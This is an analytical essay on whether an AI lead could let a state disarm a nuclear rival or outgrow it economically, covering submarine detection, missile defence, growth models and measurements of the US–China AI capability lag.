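Even a sensor that detected every submarine within its range and never raised a false alarm could miss a moving submarine. One complete sweep of an area would be certain to find a submarine that stayed still, but a moving one could slip into water already searched. In the standard model of random search, a searcher has a 63% chance of finding the submarine after enough searching to cover the area once and a 95% chance after enough to cover it three times, but the chance never reaches 100%. At 95% for each, an attacker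 looking for six submarines would have about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one.

Real sensors also raise false alarms. A search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. If there are a million decisions and one in 100,000 mistakes noise for a submarine, operators have ten false alarms to investigate every hour. Less sensitive software raises fewer false alarms but misses more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off but not remove it, and the rival can worsen it with jamming and decoys that sound like submarines.

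Geography protects each country's missile submarines differently. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones stay closer to home, in places like the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where their own aircraft, ships and mines can threaten anyone who comes looking. Stefanick expects the new sensors and drones to help the defending side first, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily in its own waters than off a distant coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to send on a distant hunt. In 1985 it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific, and by the end of its 2022 fiscal year it had 50.

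There are few missile submarines to target. The United States has fourteen, according to the Hoover Institution, and Russia has eleven, by Stefanick's 2023 count. China is expanding quickly, and Horowitz (2026), in the congressional commission testimony *China's Undersea Strategy*, called its undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Chinese submarines have a reputation for being noisy, but Stefanick quotes a retired American naval intelligence officer who told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding them when a crisis began.

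Pimpale points out that most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime, so a surprise attack could hit the others in port and would have to find only a handful. But a handful may be enough to retaliate. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Chinese submarines must carry far fewer, given the size of China's arsenal, but even a few warheads could destroy several cities.

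Researchers disagree about whether missile submarines will be able to stay hidden. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds it highly unlikely that a threat to them will appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies he examined, including quantum sensors, satellites and new acoustic methods, he found that only AI processing of sonar data improves detection, and only gradually. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues had earlier warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding from future sensors may become impossible. The Center for Maritime Strategy expects underwater drones, which are cheap and hard for submarines to hear, to adapt faster than crewed vessels.

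Some Chinese engineers make a stronger claim. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reports that a study led by Meng Hao, of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, describes an AI system that could make it nearly impossible for submarines to survive. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles put a submarine's chance of survival at 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute reply that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the target's sound. Such a network might be possible in waters that one country controls, but is much harder to imagine across the Pacific.

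The studies by Stefanick and Sanchez give the stronger evidence because they examine specific search steps and sensors. They can't rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, and Winter-Levy also leaves that possibility open.

### Command networks and automatic retaliation

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching them. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command centers and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers as deep as 700 meters. AI makes little difference to those because the problem is reaching them rather than finding them.

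Winter-Levy and Lalwani see cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear rival, and the hardest to assess. Any nuclear power's networks probably contain weaknesses, and AI is getting better at finding them. But governments use redundant systems, some with different software and some that may not be digital, and they will use AI for defense too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack would more likely buy time than prevent retaliation, and that staying in a rival's network to prepare one risks discovery and escalation.

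Cutting off a government does not necessarily disarm its forces. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Most accounts that Horowitz draws on suggest that if it detected an attack and heard nothing from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders, though people often describe it as fully automatic. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but an attacker would have to plan as though it worked.

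### Intercepting what survives

Missile defense matters most as a backup, because good interceptors could stop the missiles that a strike misses. Pimpale says this makes the scheme viable, but that present defenses are grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and each interceptor has about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead and could tell warheads from decoys, it could engage eleven warheads. If the interceptors fail independently, each warhead would have a 96% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all eleven would be only about 63%.

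The Trump administration's Golden Dome program aims to do much better, partly with orbiting interceptors that could hit missiles soon after launch. The United States dropped that idea after the 1980s because of its cost. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need about 100,000 interceptors, which would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each or $1 trillion at $10 million each, so his argument depends heavily on the price. Winter-Levy puts the spending now under discussion in the United States at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

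The simple cost-exchange ratio also leaves out the fact that, at any moment, most orbiting interceptors are too far from a launch site to help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need over 1,600 in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even at Pimpale's hoped-for price, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, while the missile in his example costs $1 million.

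This comparison makes the defense look worse than it is if the launches are spread out, because the same constellation could also intercept missiles launched elsewhere or later. Defense is expensive when many missiles are launched together from one place. If the number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles of the North Korean type at once. They would stop far fewer modern missiles, which finish their powered flight sooner, leaving less time to hit them. A surviving submarine that fired all its missiles from one spot would pose this problem.

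Decoys make interception harder still, because a convincing fake of a warhead coasting through space usually costs less than another interceptor. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on what the rival's decoys look like, and the rival can distort its missile tests to mislead anyone collecting that data. Weapons can also arrive by other means. Russia has a nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, though how close it is to deployment is disputed, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a device into the country. Interceptors could therefore make a first strike more tempting if it would destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons, but they could not easily make up for a strike that left many intact.

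### Why destroying nearly everything may not be enough

A disarming strike has to destroy every target, and small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose a rival has 300 silos, trucks and submarines in total, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 300th power.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
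|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker who wanted to be 99% sure of destroying everything could afford to miss only about one target in 30,000.

Strikes on real targets would not succeed or fail independently, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide many of them. This makes complete success more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes failure far worse. In the extreme case, the strike destroys either all 300 targets or none, so a 99% chance of destroying each target is also a 99% chance of destroying them all. The average number of survivors is still three, but that average now comes from a 1% chance that the rival's whole arsenal survives and is used to retaliate.

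Some links between parts of the strike only hurt the attacker. If one part goes wrong and alerts the rival early, the rival may launch every missile that can launch quickly. Some targets are also harder to destroy than others, and a government that fears a disarming strike will put its effort into the forces that are hardest to hit. Whatever the links, the overall chance of success can't be higher than the chance against the hardest group. If the attacker has a 60% chance of destroying all the submarines at sea, its overall chance is 60% even if it is certain to destroy everything else.

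An attacker can test a missile or a sensor, but it cannot rehearse the strike on the rival's actual submarines and command networks, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Any figure such as 99.9% would come from models of forces that the rival works hard to conceal. Edward Geist, of RAND, argues that AI will help with concealment too. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes his view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective.

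Doubt about the estimate matters more than a small change in the estimate. Suppose an attacker's advisers calculate a 99.9% chance of destroying each of the 300 targets, but there is a 10% chance that the rival has fooled them and the true figure is 50%. The chance of complete success falls from 74% to about 67%. If the rival has fooled them, about 150 targets survive.

Strategists disagree about whether disarming a nuclear rival requires complete success. Many academics think it does, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The American government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, and that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How many cities a leader would risk is a political question, so calculating how many weapons would survive a strike can't settle exactly what counts as disarmed.

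Retaliation also raises the break-even chance of success. It was 20% for a prize worth 100 points when a failed bid only meant a return to ordinary rivalry. If surviving missiles hit cities and the attacker lost 1,000 points, it would be about 93%. To have that chance of destroying all of 300 independent targets, the attacker could have no more than about a 1 in 4,400 chance of missing each one.

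That high threshold applies to launching the strike, but a government can break restraint on AI without launching one. It could build the satellites and interceptors, then decide against a strike if its estimated chance of success was too low. If it failed to gain the capability, it would be little worse off than in an ordinary rivalry, as long as the rival did not attack in the meantime. The danger of retaliation is therefore a much better reason to doubt that a government would launch a nuclear attack than to doubt that it would race. Pimpale also describes a case in which the leader shows its superiority openly and the rival gives in without a war, though whether a lead would give that kind of control is a separate question.

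### Whether the rival has time to adapt

Most of the replies so far assume that the rival has time to carry them out. Fast progress in AI challenges that assumption most. If systems went from below human ability to far above it within months, an attacker might find a rival's submarines before the rival knew that anyone could. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this to a hypothetical in which the United States suddenly acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to protect itself against the other's advances.

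Winter-Levy says the answer depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the rival adapts. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens, in which the rival's second strike is weaker than usual until it catches up. This has happened before without sudden breakthroughs. For parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy could track them well. Pimpale says the Navy could follow almost all of them, but Winter-Levy thinks the advantage was never enough for a splendid first strike.

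The parts of a disarming strike will progress at different speeds. Software could improve quickly and in secret. An AI system could suddenly become much better at finding mobile launchers in existing satellite data without the rival seeing any change, and the same may be true of new ways into the rival's computer networks. But filling the oceans with drones or putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would take years and be hard to hide. Even the Trump administration's estimate for building Golden Dome, which critics consider optimistic, was three years.

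That difference helps the rival. The capabilities that could arrive by surprise mainly threaten mobile launchers and communications, and would leave submarines at sea largely untouched. An attacker would need the slow, visible projects to counter those submarines or their missiles. By the time it completed them, the rival would have had years to disperse its forces, build decoys, put more submarines to sea or sabotage the work.

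Pimpale disagrees about who would win this contest. He estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to break out of mutual deterrence, and he expects that country to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next. Staying ahead this way is plausible when both sides depend on difficult engineering, but less so when the countermeasure is as simple as a net over a road or a fake truck. He also accepts a limit to how much AI can speed up research. If experiments and construction take a fifth of a project's time, even an AI that did everything else instantly could make the project at most five times faster.

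Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Winter-Levy thinks that testing, new plans and official approval would lag behind any sudden breakthrough, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear war. The rival's bureaucracy might also be slow to see the danger. But the rival would have the simpler task, because it needs only some of its weapons to survive, while the attacker must destroy almost all of them.

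The quality of the rival's own AI may matter more than the speed of AI progress. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons only give a country time to develop its own AI, and that a country unable to do so will eventually lose their protection. It therefore judges that Russia could fall hopelessly behind despite having many more warheads than China, while the United States would probably fail to disarm China because Chinese engineers could use AI to strengthen their country's forces.

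Even temporary deterrence can support restraint while it lasts. A government that expects its rival to be able to retaliate for the next ten years has a reason to hold back now, unless both sides know exactly when that ability will end. Pimpale's forecast covers 2032 to 2038 and depends on one country gaining a large lead, so it is far from the exact, shared date that would make restraint unravel backward.

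The chance that the United States or China could disarm the other within the next decade looks low. Known methods of finding submarines are too weak, and the defenses that might make up for that weakness would be too slow to build and too visible. The chance would be higher if one country gained a lead of several years, if AI made factories as well as engineers much more productive, or if someone found a new way to detect submarines and kept it secret. Each of these is possible, but an attacker would probably need more than one of them before its rival had time to respond.

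## Could an AI leader outgrow its rivals?

A leader that cannot disarm its rival might still outgrow it. If AI made the leader's economy grow faster every year, the rival could keep all its missiles and still end up with a tiny share of the world's output.

The main case that an AI leader could outgrow its rivals is Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. He covers only the economics and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

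### How a lead in size could grow

Most economies today grow roughly exponentially, and when two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. If one economy is eight times as big as another and both grow at 3% a year, the first will still be eight times as big in a century.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) expects AGI to speed up economic growth, provided it can do physical work as well as office work. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines, but it can't buy a larger population of workers. With AGI it could, because its output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. According to Davidson, a similar loop helped world output grow faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, as extra output supported more people. That loop broke once families stopped growing with income,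 and output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

The equation for this faster-than-exponential growth is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting output, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of *k* times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that world output is 100 points, *k* is 0.001, and a bloc with 60 points faces a bloc with 40. The leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the rival at 4%.

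| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The leader's share rises by nine percentage points in the first ten years and by 24 in the next six. The equation cannot describe a real economy much beyond year 16, since it gives the leader infinite output before year 17. Growth would slow as the leader reached the limits of technology or materials.

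Davidson also measures the lead in years. A leader 50% bigger than its rival is 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If both follow the same growth path, it stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as big as its rival and has more than 99% of their combined output.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

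Davidson raises four objections to his own argument. The first is that trading partners grow as a bloc instead of individually. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely among themselves and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. After 13 years they would have 3,000 points and the United States 37, about 1% of the total. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

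He thinks the United States might outgrow its rivals. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and the industrial era multiplied the ratio of its output to everyone else's by about eight. American output today is one third of everyone else's. If AI multiplied that ratio by eight, the United States would produce 72% of world output. The same calculation gives China, which starts at about 20%, two thirds. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Britain took four centuries to reach 8%, and the United States would be starting from a quarter of world output rather than a hundredth.

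A bloc could reach a majority of world output without any such rise. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, though they would lose their majority if Canada left.

Restraint between Washington and Beijing, however, depends on whether one can outgrow the other, not the whole world, so the choices of third countries matter a great deal. By the same equation, the American bloc, starting from its 50.5 points, would have only 60% of world output after 19 years if everyone else traded with China. If China had to grow alone from its 20 points, the bloc would be 39 times China's size by then.

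The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but a leader that had produced most of the world's output would still do so. The leader could use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms, or it could withdraw from trade gradually, which he finds especially plausible.

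His reply holds only if the damage is equal and brief. If the leader fell from 60 points to 20 while the rest fell only from 40 to 20, its lead would be gone. In the equation, a leader that dropped to 20 points at the start and recovered none of the loss would reach explosive growth in year 50 instead of year 17. He expects a quick recovery because output might by then be doubling every year or even every week, but that would help only a leader that waited until growth was already very fast.

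### Copying

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals can copy the leader, which has to discover each technology while others can buy, study or steal it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce simply by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with the computing power it used. A country that can buy access to a model can use its answers to train its own model, and one that gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

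Copying shortens the rival's delay. The table shows the leader's share of the two economies' combined output if the rival follows the leader's path after a delay.

| Rival's delay | Output grows 10% a year | Output doubles every two years | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 years | 55% | 67% | 80% | over 99.9% |
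| 6 months | 51% | 54% | 59% | 98% |

Davidson estimates that physical capital, such as machines and factories, would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that pace, a rival six months behind would still have about two fifths of the combined output. The leader would dominate only if the rival were many years behind or growth became much faster.

Copying might be too slow if the leader had far better AI. By the time engineers working at human speed had taken a robot apart and learned to build it, the leader would have replaced that model. A laboratory that used AI to do its research would also have fewer employees for spies to recruit. But a rival with its own AI could copy faster too. China has such AI, so much depends on how far behind it would be. Countries don't catch up automatically. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, output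 per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But China has the engineers and factories to copy what others invent, and it has done so for decades.

To keep rivals from copying its technology, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Davidson points out that each foreign sale makes the leader richer, but the buyers also learn from it, so maximizing a country's income and maximizing its share of world output require different policies. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell to them. In his example, American AI instructs workers in German factories on how to build robots, which then help build the next generation of robots in Germany. A ban on such sales would cost American companies a great deal and might send their customers to Chinese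 competitors.

He sees two ways a country might make the effort anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and block trade. More probably, the United States and its allies could extend their current export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind.

### Whether the winners would turn on each other

The fourth objection is that one bloc outgrowing the rest would set a precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that, if a single country outgrew the rest, its government could stop any faction from splitting off.

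The objection has more force against the allied bloc that he considers most likely. The United States produces 25 of that bloc's 50.5 points. Once the rest of the world had fallen behind, the United States would need only a little more growth before it could leave its allies behind too. Allied governments can foresee this, and those that control something essential, as the Dutch do with ASML, would have a reason to keep other customers.

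Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort, or whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output. Against China, several governments would have to keep up the effort and forgo profitable trade for years.

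### Unclaimed resources

Even a very large economic lead might not last, because others would eventually catch up if the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson therefore argues separately that a country could use a temporary lead to take resources nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and, above all, the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took the rest could hold more than 99.9% of all the resources in the solar system.

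He doubts that this would create a lead where none existed. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries foresaw that they would be at its mercy if it took more. It could take more if arriving first gave a large advantage, which he considers plausible but does not try to settle. He is more confident that a country with 90% of world output could make its position permanent by taking 90% of the resources beyond Earth.

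This part of the argument depends on technology much further away than AGI. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States and China have both joined, also forbids countries to claim territory in space. A leader strong enough to take the solar system might ignore the treaty, but its rivals would then have a clear breach to respond to.

### Would growth speed up this much?

In Davidson's scenario, the leader pulls away from its rivals only if its output eventually doubles every couple of years, or grows about 40% a year. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

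*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others to forecast American growth under different assumptions about AI. In the fastest scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even then, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. At that rate, a 14-year lead would give the leader 62% of the combined output, up from 60%. Experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

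The main reason for doubt is what economists call weak links. Production consists of many tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks that machines can't do limit total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. For software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, total output would rise by about 2%. For cognitive work worth a third of the economy, it would rise by less than a fifth if tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as they assume. If substitution is easier, the gain could be half or even more than threefold, so the result depends heavily on how easily tasks can be substituted, which is hard to measure.

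Their preliminary simulations also project future growth. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines across the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this fast case, output would take about seven years to double at the 2040 growth rate.

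Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still. He puts the total productivity gain from AI at no more than 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). But his estimate is for AI that firms could realistically adopt soon, so it is weak evidence about the effect of machines that could do nearly every job.

In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. Weak links do not prevent explosive growth in the model if automation advances fast enough.

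Economists dispute whether AI will advance that fast. The evidence so far comes mostly from AI research, where *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold for runaway progress but are probably approaching it. A country with runaway progress in software would still be short of factories and robots. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not.

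Both camps agree that growth would explode if machines took over every essential task, but they disagree about how soon that could happen. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, if AI can broadly replace human labor, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is about 50%. Those odds are high enough to take seriously over a century, but they give governments little reason to expect dominance within ten years.

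### A last period or a long decline?

A rival could see that it was being outgrown. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an industry run by robots would grow fairly gradually at first, because people would have to help build the first robots. Factories and power stations are hard to hide, and an export ban has to be public to work. In the example with 60 points against 40, the leader would be growing at 15% a year by year ten, more than twice as fast as its rival, but would still have only 69% of the two sides' combined output.

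The leader would not have to break any rule on the use of force to outgrow its rivals. The United Nations Charter forbids attacking a country, but not investing more than it does or refusing to sell to it. A rival might therefore struggle to identify a breach that deserved punishment. Any breach of restraint would probably be the work on dangerous AI that made the growth possible, which might have been done in secret years earlier.

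A poorer rival can also remain dangerous. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Moscow. Over time, growth could weaken a poorer rival's ability to resist by paying for a disarming strike. Pimpale's orbiting interceptors might cost $1 trillion, which is about 1.7% of a year's output for a bloc with 60% of today's world economy. After the 25-fold growth in the example, it would be less than 0.1%. But the rival would have years to prepare countermeasures.

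In the repeated game with the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint can survive a large decline in the rival's power. Let *P* be the leader's yearly payoff once the rival retaliates, which was one point in the earlier examples. As the rival falls behind, its retaliation does less harm and *P* rises, but restraint holds until *P* passes about 2.8, compared with the three points a year that restraint brings. A rival could therefore deter a breach if it could still cut the leader's yearly payoff from restraint by about 7%. Sabotage or a cyberattack might do that much damage, and would be a more credible threat than a nuclear war over a broken understanding about AI.

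This calculation assumes the rival has stopped declining. A leader that expects the decline to continue will defect sooner. If both governments knew the year in which retaliation would stop mattering, that year would be the last period of the game, and restraint would in theory fail well before it. They are unlikely to agree on such a year when growth forecasts range from unlimited growth within six years to 2.5% a year in 2075. The rival's threats therefore seem more likely to lose force over a long period than to disappear.

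If output doubled every month, a six-month lead would be enough for near-total economic dominance. The rival might not have time to copy the leader, find new trading partners or retaliate before its response stopped mattering. The prospect of outgrowing a rival would give a government much reason to abandon restraint now only if it expected growth that fast and expected to get there first.

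## How long an AI lead lasts

Whether a leader in AI could disarm or outgrow its rival depends largely on how far ahead it is and whether the distance grows.

An AI lead can be measured by how long a country stays ahead or by how long its rival takes to match each new capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag matters more for a decisive advantage than the years spent ahead, because it is the time a leader has to exploit a capability before its rival has it too. A country could stay seven months ahead for thirty years without ever becoming safe from retaliation.

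### Measuring a lag

Most estimates of an AI lead measure how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the rival's best model is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with the forward-looking gap, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

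An estimate of the lead depends on its date, because laboratories release models at intervals. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a rival releases a model every four months, each as good as the frontier was six months earlier. The rival is six months behind on release day and nearly ten months behind just before the next release. An estimate based on release dates gives six months.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over days. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

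A third method gives a longer lag still. The average gap was eight index points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes almost seven months. The same scores can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models as open weights, so open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones, though the two groups are not identical. Two government bodies have tested Chinese models directly. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, as if the models were students sitting an exam. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,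 using 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, more broadly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch has since applied its index method to cyber tests.

| Evaluator and date (2026) | Models | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
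| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter match |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The figures for GLM-5.2 in the CAISI rows come from comparing its release in June with those of the American models it matched.

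Most of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on tests that CAISI chose in advance, including some that nobody outside could have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Tests can also overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original.

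CAISI, which is part of the US government, found a widening gap, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it has a political agenda. Other measurements show a roughly constant gap. In cyber, British testers found that the gap narrowed, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. These evaluators have different interests and methods, but none puts the lag much above eight months.

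### Reading parity into a benchmark

Some widely quoted figures suggest that China barely lags the US. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a similar finding from October by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a gap of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year.

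The gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach the top of a test, even if one is much better at harder work. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Parity on a benchmark does not establish military parity, though people often confuse the two. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in a comparison of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as suddenly reset. A week later, two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3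 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the strongest American models 28.5.

Those tests were preliminary and covered only hacking, but hacking is closer to military use than website design is. Even equal scores on them would not make two armed forces equal. Each would still have to build its model into its weapons and networks, and the side with the weaker model might do that faster.

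### What a few months are worth

One way to convert a lag in months into a gap in capability is to compare time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If horizons double every four months, a four-month lag is one doubling, so the rival's model can handle a four-hour task when the leader's can handle an eight-hour one. In hacking, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months and the lag of GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, at 5.7 months, which is also one doubling.

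The same lag is worth more when progress is faster. This table gives the ratio of the leader's horizon to the rival's.

| Lag | Horizon doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

A steady lag is therefore reassuring only if the pace of AI progress is also steady. If progress sped up enough, a government could stay six months behind while its disadvantage grew from less than twofold to 64-fold.

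A model can also do more when it is given more computation. In the same hacking study, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers reran its failed tasks with a larger computing budget. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the Chinese lag. A country with more chips can give its models more computation and run more copies at once. Estimates of the lag in months don't include this, so they probably understate the American advantage in practice.

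What a leader could do with a six-month lead depends on the weapon. Six months might be enough to find a way into a rival's command network, but not to build what an attack on submarines would need. Defenders can also use the time. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build complete software exploits on its own, to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable.

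### How rivals catch up

China's AI lag behind the United States is shorter than the gap in computing power alone would produce. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at about 16 times China's and cites an estimate that this should produce a lag of about 13 months. The measured lag is about half that, so China must be catching up partly in ways that need fewer chips.

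Published work is the most ordinary of these. A paper or a downloadable model lets everyone else skip the failed experiments behind it, which helps both countries. For example, DeepSeek published methods for getting more out of fewer chips, and American laboratories were free to copy them.

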